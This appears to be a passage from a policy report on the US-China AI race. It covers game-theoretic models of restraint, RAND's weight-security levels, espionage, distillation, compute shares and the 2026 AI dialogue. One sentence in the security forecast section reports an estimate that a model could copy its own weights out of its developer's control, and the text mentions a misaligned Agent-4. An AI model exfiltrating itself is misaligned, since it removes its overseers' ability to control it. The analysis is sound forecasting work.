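Governments could also change the result by making second place less frightening. If the loser's payoff were 7 instead of 2, the left side would fall to 0.75, and even a shared cost of 1 would make restraint stable. This gives some support to the Intelligence Rising facilitators, who came to think that rivals should agree in advance to protect the loser's independence.

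### How much trust restraint needs

In the second game, the right choice depends on what a country expects its rival to do. With these payoffs, the United States should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that China will. If the shared harm were 10, the threshold would fall to 20%. The more a government fears losing control of AI, therefore, the less assurance it needs from inspections that its rival is holding back.

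However, both governments must share this fear for them to hold back. Suppose China believes the cost is 3, while the United States believes it is 1. The United States accelerates whatever China does. China knows this and gets a payoff of 3 by accelerating and 1 by holding back, so it accelerates too. A government that sees little danger therefore brings both into the race, much as American officials do in AI 2027 when they turn down China's offers to slow down. Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments judge the risks alike, and list this assumption among the model's limitations.

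They also assume that a second racer adds no danger once the first has started. Mutual racing therefore remains stable however great the shared harm, because a government that thinks disaster is already likely has no reason to stay out. The assumption may be wrong, since two hurried projects could mean two chances of losing control, which is how the dice work in Intelligence Rising. If one country racing lowered every country's payoff by 3 and two racing lowered it by 6, a country facing a racer would get 0 by joining in and 1 by staying out. Holding back would then be the best choice whatever the other country did. Whether each new reckless project adds danger, or most of it comes from the first, therefore matters as much as the total risk.

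### What changes when AGI seems close

In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in every round whether to accelerate, until AGI arrives, and they earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. If one accelerates, the other can punish it by doing the same, and both accelerate from then on.

An example based on the first table, where racing was dominant, shows how this works. Each country earns 1 a round if both hold back and 0.8 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 1.5 for that round. If the chance of AGI is 10% in each round, holding back is worth 15 in the long run and breaking the agreement about 13, so both countries keep to it. At 50%, holding back is worth 7 and breaking the agreement 7.15, so the agreement fails.

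The payoffs from AGI are the same in both cases, but the agreement fails when AGI is near because fewer rounds remain in which to benefit from ordinary AI or punish cheating. A government that expects AGI next year has less to fear from retaliation than one that expects it in ten years, so expecting AGI soon makes an agreement harder to keep even though it makes one seem more urgent. Countries must also detect cheating before they can punish it, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs reliable verification.

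In the model, the chance of AGI in each round is the same whether the countries accelerate or hold back, so restraint makes AGI safer but does not delay it. The supporters of AI 2040 want a ten-year delay for safety research, but the model does not include any benefit from such a delay. If slowing down provided useful time, agreements would be worth more than they are in these calculations.

### From racing to preventive attack

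RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models a race in which the two countries can interfere with each other. In the model, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but sabotage is the dominant strategy for both. The paper then adds "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, repeated decisions and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each addition makes the rivalry less stable.

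Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope for a different outcome. If deterrence works, governments make threats but seldom have to carry them out, because a country can avoid attack by staying away from the red line. In the RAND model, each country does best by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so restraint offers no protection. Real governments could move from deterrence to mutual sabotage if they couldn't tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one and decided to disrupt both.

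Another RAND paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, looks at what leaders would have to believe before they attacked. According to the newsletter Import AI, it finds an attack most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's advantage to last.

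A rough calculation shows why all these beliefs matter. Suppose a government puts the harm of being permanently dominated at 100 and the harm it would suffer from attacking, including retaliation, at 30, and thinks an attack has a 60% chance of stopping its rival. It will attack if it believes the probability that the rival is about to achieve dominance is above 50%, since 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 is 30. If it expects to catch up within a few years, it might put the harm of domination at only 40. Even if it were certain that its rival was about to succeed, an attack would then prevent only 24 of expected harm, less than the 30 it would suffer from attacking.

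Aschenbrenner wants American officials to hold beliefs close to those that make an attack attractive, and Hendrycks and his co-authors start from similar beliefs. Import AI describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI might become may make leaders more willing to attack, but keeping quiet will leave them unprepared when it arrives. Hendrycks and Khoja favor explaining, because they expect intelligence agencies to work it out for themselves and think governments should settle their limits before a crisis.

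RAND's Breakwater simulation concerns the same decision, so it is relevant to the argument over MAIM. If countries that expect AGI soon attack even after exchanging clear warnings, Mazarr's fear of a hair trigger is justified. If they attack less often once each knows what the other will tolerate, Hendrycks and Khoja have a good case for talking about red lines now.

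## Espionage and weight theft: the assumptions and the evidence

How easily one country can sabotage or steal from another's AI project depends on how well the developer guards it. Aschenbrenner and AI 2027 both present American companies as unable to keep Chinese intelligence from taking what it most wants. In AI 2027, China steals the weights of a finished model, while Aschenbrenner puts more emphasis on the methods for building the next one.

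### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposed a scale for judging such claims, drawing on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Each security level (SL) corresponds to the strongest attacker a system could probably stop. The resources in the table come from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the AI 2027 supplement on spying and hacking, which uses RAND's definitions.

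| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Budget | Time and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Several days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million | Several months, about 10 professionals |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Up to $10 million | A year, about 100 people |
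| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | Several years, about 1,000 people |

Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it, and the cost rises steeply. RAND asks for two independent layers of protection at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that an attacker who defeats one still faces the others. At SL5, a company would keep its weights on a completely isolated network except where customers were using the model.

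In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Specialists have since begun to turn SL5 into detailed requirements, and a first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026. The think tank IFP has proposed a national sprint to reach SL5.

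### Why secrets are harder to protect than weights

RAND designed its scale for weights. Dean rates weights and secrets separately, because a company can guard one well and the other badly. To reach a given level for weights, a company needs a 95% chance of stopping the corresponding attacker from copying its best model within two months. For secrets, Dean considers the most useful 10 kilobytes of text, or three to four pages, from everything the company learned in the past month. The company needs a 95% chance of losing no more than one kilobyte of this, about a paragraph.

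Dean says stealing secrets takes about a millionth as much data as stealing weights, but his figures of one kilobyte a month for secrets and two terabytes for weights give a ratio of about two billion. Copying a 10-terabyte model in two months would mean sending out about two megabytes per second continuously, and a data centre can watch for traffic on that scale or limit it. Limiting traffic would not stop someone from memorising a paragraph of secret information.

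*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's levels to algorithmic secrets, drawing on consultations with 20 experts. The experts thought leaks through people were highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. Some leaks happen without a spy, because employees talk about their work at conferences and parties. Even the most valuable ideas can be easy to steal. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is simple enough that someone could have learned it by overhearing a phone call.

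Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly propose dividing up the work so that few people know a whole method. At the top levels this could require isolated offices, intensive vetting, and limits on travel, remote work and communication. Because researchers rely on talking to one another, protecting secrets would probably slow a company's research more than protecting weights would.

### The AI 2027 security forecast

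Dean forecasts both kinds of protection at OpenBrain and the number of employees who know its most important secrets. A compromised employee is one who leaks to the other side, either as a spy or under coercion.

| OpenBrain | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security level for weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Security level for secrets | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
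| Employees with access to key secrets | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Compromised employees | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

When China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, OpenBrain's weights are at level 3, and China can mount the kind of operation that only level 5 should stop. That doesn't make success certain, because Dean requires level 5 to stop 95% of such operations, and a company that stopped 90% would still fall short. He therefore needs other evidence that the theft would work.

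Some of the evidence comes from anonymous polls at two security workshops. At one in Berkeley in November 2024, 27 of the 30 participants answered. Twenty-one agreed that a state would most likely steal the weights of a leading American model before 2030, and two disagreed. Seventeen thought no company would reach SL5 without government help and either a legal requirement or strong incentives. Fifteen doubted that even a government programme costing more than $100 billion could reach that level within six months, while six thought it could.

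A large majority expected a theft, but people who attend a workshop on AI security probably worry about theft more than most of their colleagues do. The question also covered theft by any state over about five years, so the answers are some evidence that a theft is likely at some point, but little evidence about whether China would manage it in early 2027.

The other poll, in January 2025, had only 10 participants. They gave a 47% chance that Washington would discover a theft of weights within a month, and a 33% chance that, if it found out, it would intervene urgently to bring security up to SL5 within six months. They gave a 42% chance that Stargate, or a data centre of similar size, would reach SL5 before 2028.

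In AI 2027, Washington discovers the theft within a month, and OpenBrain raises the security of its weights from level 3 to level 5 in about 12 months. Dean raised the participants' odds because his scenario has faster AI progress and a more involved government than they may have had in mind. The 12-month figure is his own estimate. If the security upgrade took two years, American models would remain vulnerable to Chinese theft for the rest of the scenario.

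Dean assumes that in 2024 China had compromised 0.5% of the employees with access to key secrets, and that this share rises to 1% in 2026. The lower figure roughly matches the proportion of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. A modern AI company differs from a wartime weapons programme in many ways, but even a much lower rate would make it likely that at least one employee was compromised. If each of 2,000 employees had a 0.1% chance of being compromised, there would be an 86% chance that at least one was.

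At Dean's rate of 0.5%, the chance that at least one of 200 employees is a spy is 63%. The January participants put it at 51% for 200 researchers in an American government project, even if officials had chosen them to avoid spies, and at 32% for a Chinese project. OpenBrain gets rid of its last spy by limiting access to about 100 people, which it can do only because AI has taken over most of the research. A company that still needs 2,000 researchers couldn't limit access that much.

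A model could also copy its own weights out of a company's control. Dean estimates a 30% chance that OpenBrain's best model could do this by December 2027, despite level 5 protection, partly because the model might by then be writing most of the security software.

### Why China steals only once

In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 but no later model. One of the scenario's authors has since called a second theft a toss-up. The team settled on one theft because OpenBrain and the US government could quickly make another attempt slower and harder, partly by removing high-capacity internet connections from the data centres. China was also only two or three months behind by then, so it had less to gain from a second theft that would take much more effort.

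A reader who commented on the draft before publication later doubted this, and guessed that China would have stolen at least the results of the later training of Agent-3 or Agent-4, and probably the full weights too. Developers had moved towards smaller models that get more of their ability from this later training, and models might be compressed further. A limit on outgoing traffic delays a thief less when the files are smaller.

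The same reader pointed out that OpenBrain has only three main models before its security becomes good, so a second theft would mean China had stolen two of the three. If one of them was Agent-4, shutting it down in America would no longer remove the danger, because China would be running the same misaligned system.

### What a stolen model is worth

A stolen model loses its value quickly. Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If China began stealing a new American model on the day it was finished and the theft took two months, Chinese companies could match the stolen model on their own about four months later.

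Those four months could be worth much more if the model speeds up research. Dean gives the Chinese developer a speed-up of 1.5 in December 2026, while Agent-2 triples the pace of research at OpenBrain. Four months of work produce six months of ordinary algorithmic progress at a speed-up of 1.5, and 12 months at a speed-up of 3. The thief would therefore gain another six months of progress in addition to the model, which helps explain why Chinese intelligence in AI 2027 waits for Agent-2 instead of taking Agent-1.

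That calculation assumes China could use Agent-2 as well as OpenBrain does, which would take a similar number of chips. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI compute. If both countries used the same share of their compute to run the same model, China could run one copy for every 16 in America. In AI 2027, American companies have about seven times China's compute in August 2027, so a stolen model would help China less in the real world of late 2026 than in the scenario.

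Other uses need far fewer chips. A government that wanted to hack with a stolen model or study its weaknesses might need only a few copies. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Whoever holds the weights can also use the model without its developer's restrictions or monitoring. A stolen model could therefore be dangerous even if it did little to help China win the race.

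Stolen methods stay useful longer than stolen weights because a country can reuse them in later models, which is the best argument for Aschenbrenner's emphasis on methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an adversary who learned to train models on human feedback before anyone published the technique, and who could then have made every later model more useful. The same secret is much more useful to a large Chinese company than to a small state that lacks the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

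Aschenbrenner expects American secrets to be worth as much as a 10-fold or even 100-fold increase in compute within a few years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that better algorithms roughly tripled what developers could do with the same compute each year between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, American developers would need about two years of progress that no rival discovered or stole to gain a tenfold advantage, and more than four years to gain a hundredfold one.

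A six-month gap between American and Chinese models suggests that Chinese methods aren't years behind. American secrets may already be leaking, as Aschenbrenner feared, or Chinese researchers may be finding the same methods themselves. Better security could open up a large American lead if secrets are leaking, but it would achieve much less if Chinese researchers are finding the methods independently. We can't tell from the gap alone which explanation is right.

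### What spies and hackers have taken

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Authorities arrested the employee in March 2024, three months before Aschenbrenner published his essay, so the case supports his view that insiders could steal AI secrets but not his forecast of what would leak afterwards.

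In October 2026, federal agents arrested a Saudi national who worked as an engineer at OpenAI and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. A court has yet to test these accusations. If they are true, the scenarios are too narrow in treating China as the only country whose spies matter, and a company that screened only for links to China would miss some of the threat.

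Outside hackers have also reached the companies' internal systems. In 2023, one took details about GPT-4 from OpenAI, which said the hacker had reached only message channels open to the whole company. Aschenbrenner, who still worked there, wrote an internal memo that year called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after the hack.

In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. Through those accounts they reached some internal systems, including the store that holds most of OpenAI's code. OpenAI thanked them and said the store doesn't contain model weights or other critical details of its models. In late October another start-up, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked Anthropic and reached channels where Anthropic employees discussed sensitive details of the company's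 models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic account records.

Three researchers have far fewer resources than a state, so the July break-in fits Dean's forecast that OpenBrain's secrets would still be at level 2 in December 2026. It also shows a weakness in RAND's scale, which ranks attackers mainly by money, time and staff. If AI lets a small team do what once took a large one, a company's security level can fall even though its defences haven't changed.

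Nobody knows how many spies work at these companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, says he is "90% sure" that both have Chinese spies. On Dean's assumptions, a company with 2,000 well-informed employees would almost certainly have a spy. Both are estimates, so their agreement doesn't confirm that the spies exist.

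OpenAI has responded to years of staff complaints. In August 2026 it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to a person familiar with the matter. It says it now reviews its internal tools regularly, and in November it said it was planning another "security sprint". Will DePue, a researcher who left in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", which is close to Aschenbrenner's argument that commercial competition discourages companies from protecting themselves.

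The companies' formal commitments are hard to compare with the scenarios. RAND noted in 2024 that several companies had promised to match their security to the risks of their models but had not yet defined concrete plans to do so. OpenAI's recent steps, which include extra engineers and regular reviews, may be substantial, but an outsider can't tell from them which of the attackers RAND describes the company could stop.

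### Copying models by training on their outputs

American companies and agencies now complain most about this kind of copying, known as distillation. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller ones, but the complaints are about Chinese companies that allegedly distil American models without permission.

According to Fox News, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in early 2026 of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In April the White House accused China-based groups of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said this let them release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department asked its diplomats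 to raise the matter with other governments.

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. TechRadar quoted the embassy as saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights."

In September, three American security agencies issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies. According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The six are the three that Anthropic had accused plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, according to Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have 'Systematically' Siphoned AI Models* (2026), which dates the practice to at least 2024.

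Chinese companies have quite likely copied American models this way, since two rival American companies and three government agencies say so, although outsiders can't check the account records behind the claims. It is much harder to establish whether copying is the core of the companies' strategy, because that would require showing how good Chinese models would be without it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success at least partly to algorithmic innovations, and 80,000 Hours describes the company as unusually good at getting results from few chips.

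An experiment by OpenAI gives some idea of what someone gains by copying a model. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the company trained two versions of the same student model on a more capable model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version's training data included the stronger model's exact reasoning, which OpenAI normally hides, while the other's included only the summaries that customers get.

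At first, the student that had seen the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, it stayed ahead only when it could use the largest amount of compute OpenAI tested; with less, the other student did better. This suggests that hiding a model's reasoning only somewhat limits copying, since a copier can learn a lot from what any customer sees. The experiment covered two kinds of task, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its protections work.

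Those protections have improved quickly. In an internal test, automated attempts to recover a model's reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week. It attributes some of the copying attempts to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot.

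Dean's forecast has no separate level for distillation, although RAND had listed it among the ways to obtain a model's abilities. Unlike stealing weights, distillation requires the copier to train a model on its own compute, and the result usually won't match the original exactly. The copier also needs access to the original, so it can't distill a model that a company uses only internally. In AI 2027, Agent-2 is used only internally when China steals its weights.

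Distillation can therefore help Chinese companies stay within a few months of what American companies sell, but it can't get them to the frontier. If American companies keep more of their best models to themselves, as Anthropic has done with Mythos Preview, distillation will become less useful and stealing weights more attractive.

Chinese companies have begun to hold models back too. Dean expected them to publish freely until early 2027, because as followers they had little to hide. In November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had released its latest flagship model without the weights. The Chinese government had also proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and perhaps restricting "world-leading" language models. China is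 becoming more secretive somewhat earlier than Dean forecast, and apparently for a different reason. In AI 2027, China fears American sabotage after stealing Agent-2, while the export proposal is about keeping control of dangerous capabilities.

### No confirmed theft of weights by a state

By late November 2026, no company or government had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a leading American model. Weights have leaked in other ways, and RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. It cites a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both leaks became public because the weights appeared online, whereas a government that stole weights would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret.

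The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has already stolen a leading model, and a 30% chance that such a theft would be public by now. Hearing of no theft should lower the first estimate only to about 15%. These numbers are invented, but the change will be small whenever most thefts stay secret.

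The lack of reported weight theft as of November 2026 is even weaker evidence against AI 2027, because in that scenario China doesn't steal any weights until February 2027.

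## China in the scenarios and China on the record

Western authors wrote most of these scenarios and exercises, which tend to portray China in the same way. In them, a single leadership decides for the whole country and can order companies to pool their work. They show China as having fewer chips than the United States, wanting to reach AGI first, stealing what it can't build, and asking for a deal when it is losing. The evidence available by late 2026 on Chinese policy, chips, models and diplomacy is enough to check most of this portrayal.

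### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Many people who study Chinese policy doubt that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the race "a powerful, yet misleading narrative". Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution in Washington, made a similar case to a committee of Congress in April 2026. His *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology and are not trying to achieve AGI.

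The government's main planning document is the 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy up to 2030. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) points out that it is the first such plan since today's kind of AI became popular and American chip controls began. The plan mentions embodied AI, which learns by acting in the physical world through robots or self-driving cars. According to American Affairs, a policy journal, the most influential view in China treats AI as something like electricity, but supporters of embodied AI do want AGI. They doubt that larger language models will lead to it and think machines that learn from the world will. Spending on robots could therefore fit either view, so it doesn't show by itself whether Beijing is pursuing AGI.

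Chinese companies are more open about AGI than the government is. High Capacity's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) finds that technology leaders and researchers talk about it freely, while policymakers don't seem focused on a race. In January 2026, industry figures played down the idea that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026).

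Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research organisation, argues that AGI is a critical objective of Chinese state planning. It cites the national AI plan of 2017, which covers "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". This shows that officials were interested in general AI long before ChatGPT, but the line about mathematical theory includes no deadline or commitment to be first. The foundation's stronger argument is that China has combined frontier research and practical use in one state-directed project. If so, promoting wide use of AI also builds up the companies, data centres and engineers that an AGI programme would need, and Beijing could shift towards AGI without starting from nothing.

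*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, takes a position between these views. It interprets Chinese policy in four ways and concludes that the truth is a messy mixture of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it isn't the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and it may never become one.

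Spending seems to support the sceptics, though it is hard to interpret. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026). The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But American law stops Chinese companies from buying the best chips, so a low Chinese total could reflect a lack of opportunity as much as a lack of ambition.

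China's purchases of the chips it is allowed to buy are better evidence of how long it expects the race to last. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that there had been "a paucity of orders" for it while China built up its own chip industry. A government that expected the race to end in a year or two would presumably buy every H200 it could. Passing them up makes more sense if it expects a long contest and wants to stop depending on American suppliers. However, Bessent was defending his own administration's chip policy, and licence conditions may also have discouraged buyers.

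CNAS doubts that China is racing, but it still wants Washington to prepare for a Chinese AGI. It recommends an exercise to explore at what point, and by what means, Washington might act to keep China from reaching AGI. It also recommends preparing to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, has said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centres. Some of the American players in RAND's Cyber Surprise had similar ideas.

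### China's share of the chips

AI 2027 puts China's share of the world's AI compute at 12% in mid-2026, equivalent to 3 million Nvidia H100 chips. Published estimates of the real share range from 5 to 15%, largely because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) sorts chips by owner. A later Epoch AI project uses customs records to estimate which country the chips ended up in. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) quotes an older Epoch AI figure.

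| Estimate | China's share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Just over 5% | Leading chips owned by Chinese companies, leaving out smuggled chips and computing rented abroad |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | About 10% | Chips that have ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made ones |
| Tao, November 2025 | About 15% | China's national share, on the older estimate |

Smuggling could account for much of the gap between the first two rows. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some may have come through Malaysia. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports.

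Epoch AI estimates that the 660,000 make up roughly a third of China's compute, which puts the total at about 2 million. In AI 2027, the total doubles from 1.5 million to 3 million over the year to mid-2026. With steady growth, it would reach 2.1 million at the end of 2025. AI 2027 came out in April 2025, so this was a good forecast, although the uncertainty about smuggling alone means the real total could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.9 million.

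Epoch AI's count, based on customs data, puts 72% of AI compute in the United States, about seven times China's share. AI 2027 depicts the same ratio in August 2027. 80,000 Hours reports a 16-fold gap, which is closer to the gap in ownership, since American cloud companies own about 80% of the world's advanced AI compute and Chinese companies about 5%. For a government that wanted to run a stolen model, the location of the chips would matter, regardless of who owned them. Measured by location, China would have about as much use for a stolen model as it does in AI 2027.

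Neither count includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a wide range for these, from 670,000 to 9 million H100 equivalents. The lower figure would add a third to the compute inside China, and the higher one would more than quintuple it. A Chinese company is unlikely to put stolen weights on an American provider's machines, but it could train its own models there.

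The US government tried to limit this on 16 November 2026 with a rule that requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

Domestic chips are unlikely to close the gap soon. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, at least on paper, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, its output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would reach only about 11% even if it smuggled in ten times as much of the necessary memory as China could supply that year.

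*Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a critical post about one of Huawei's systems, objects that AI 2027's compute forecast "basically completely ignores China" as a producer of chips. According to a reply quoted in the post, Huawei's system is about half as cost-efficient as American ones, and American investment is four to five times China's. The reply also gives China a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, when it may be able to make its own advanced lithography machines and American companies may be short of electricity. That possibility matters much more to the scenario now that the AI Futures Project has moved its date for superintelligence to 2030, because a race that ran a few years late could reach its critical stage just as America's advantage in chips was shrinking.

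### How many months behind?

In AI 2027, the fictional Chinese company DeepCent is six months behind its American rival, OpenBrain, in mid-2026. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. It bases this on its Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

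Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, seems to contradict this. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026), the survey found that the gap "has effectively closed" and that the two countries' models have traded the lead several times since early 2025. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model led its closest Chinese rival by 2.7%.

Stanford's 2.7% is a difference in scores, and even a small difference can take months to make up. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months, or 8 points, on its index. GPT-5.2 scores about 152 on that index, so a four-month lag is a gap of only about 5%. Stanford's figure comes from a different scale and can't be converted into months this way, but it is compatible with a lag that would matter a great deal in AI 2027. The two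 sources still disagree about whether a Chinese model has ever led.

The open-weight figure is an imperfect measure of China's lag. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but the figure also includes other countries' open models and excludes Chinese models whose developers don't release the weights.

Even with one index, the estimated lag depends on how the analyst measures it. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American ones. Suppose American models score 140 in January and 150 in July, and a Chinese model scores 146 in November. The lag is ten months if counted from the first American model and four if counted from the second. A straight line between the American scores reaches 146 in the second half of April, which makes the lag about six and a half months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*,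 scaling01 prefers a similar method, fitting smooth curves to the scores.

All these comparisons leave out the models that companies keep in-house. Still, six months was a reasonable forecast for mid-2026.

### No national project so far

AI 2027 matches the record less well on how China organises its research. In the scenario, by the end of 2026 China has begun to nationalise that research, is pooling model weights and is sending most new chips to a guarded zone at Tianwan.

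In October 2026 Epoch AI still described six leading Chinese firms that each had to earn revenue, from consumer apps, paid access to models, work for businesses and government, licence fees, and cloud services or advertising. Many Chinese companies do share weights in the sense that they publish their models, which both domestic rivals and OpenAI can download. Sharing weights secretly within a state-led collective would be almost the opposite.

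The chips are also dispersed. Tao describes a government-led expansion across several regions. One of the best-documented sites is Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 4% of China's total at the end of 2025 and 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

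In AI 2027, the zone contains 40% of China's compute by February 2027. If the national total is 3 million H100 equivalents, the zone would have 1.2 million, about 15 times as many as Horinger. At Horinger's rate of power use, it would need about 2.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of such sites partly from satellite images of their cooling equipment, and China would struggle to hide one this large.

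The AI Futures Project could answer that nationalisation is still coming, only later than predicted, since the team now expects the rest of the story to happen later too. A government that already controls so much of the economy could also merge its AI companies quickly. For now, though, Chinese officials, companies and rival schools of researchers seem to want somewhat different things, whereas most scenarios treat China as a single player.

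The American government isn't a single player either. In November, Bessent played down his differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that officials in Beijing blame divisions inside the administration for the latest controls and see good relations with Trump himself as their best protection.

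### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, officials held exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls candid and constructive. At the end of the visit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about incidents.

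The two governments published separate accounts of the talks, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them side by side. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised another exchange by November. The Chinese State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be in November. The two texts are otherwise nearly identical, and neither limits what either country may build.

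"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the dialogue isn't specifically about systems that far surpass people. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and its own documents kept the old term.

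An incident channel requires little of either government, but it needs rules that didn't exist in September. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and employ technical staff to handle the warnings. His example of an incident that would trigger a warning is an AI agent that gets into websites or networks in the other country without permission. Chan suggests a higher threshold, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

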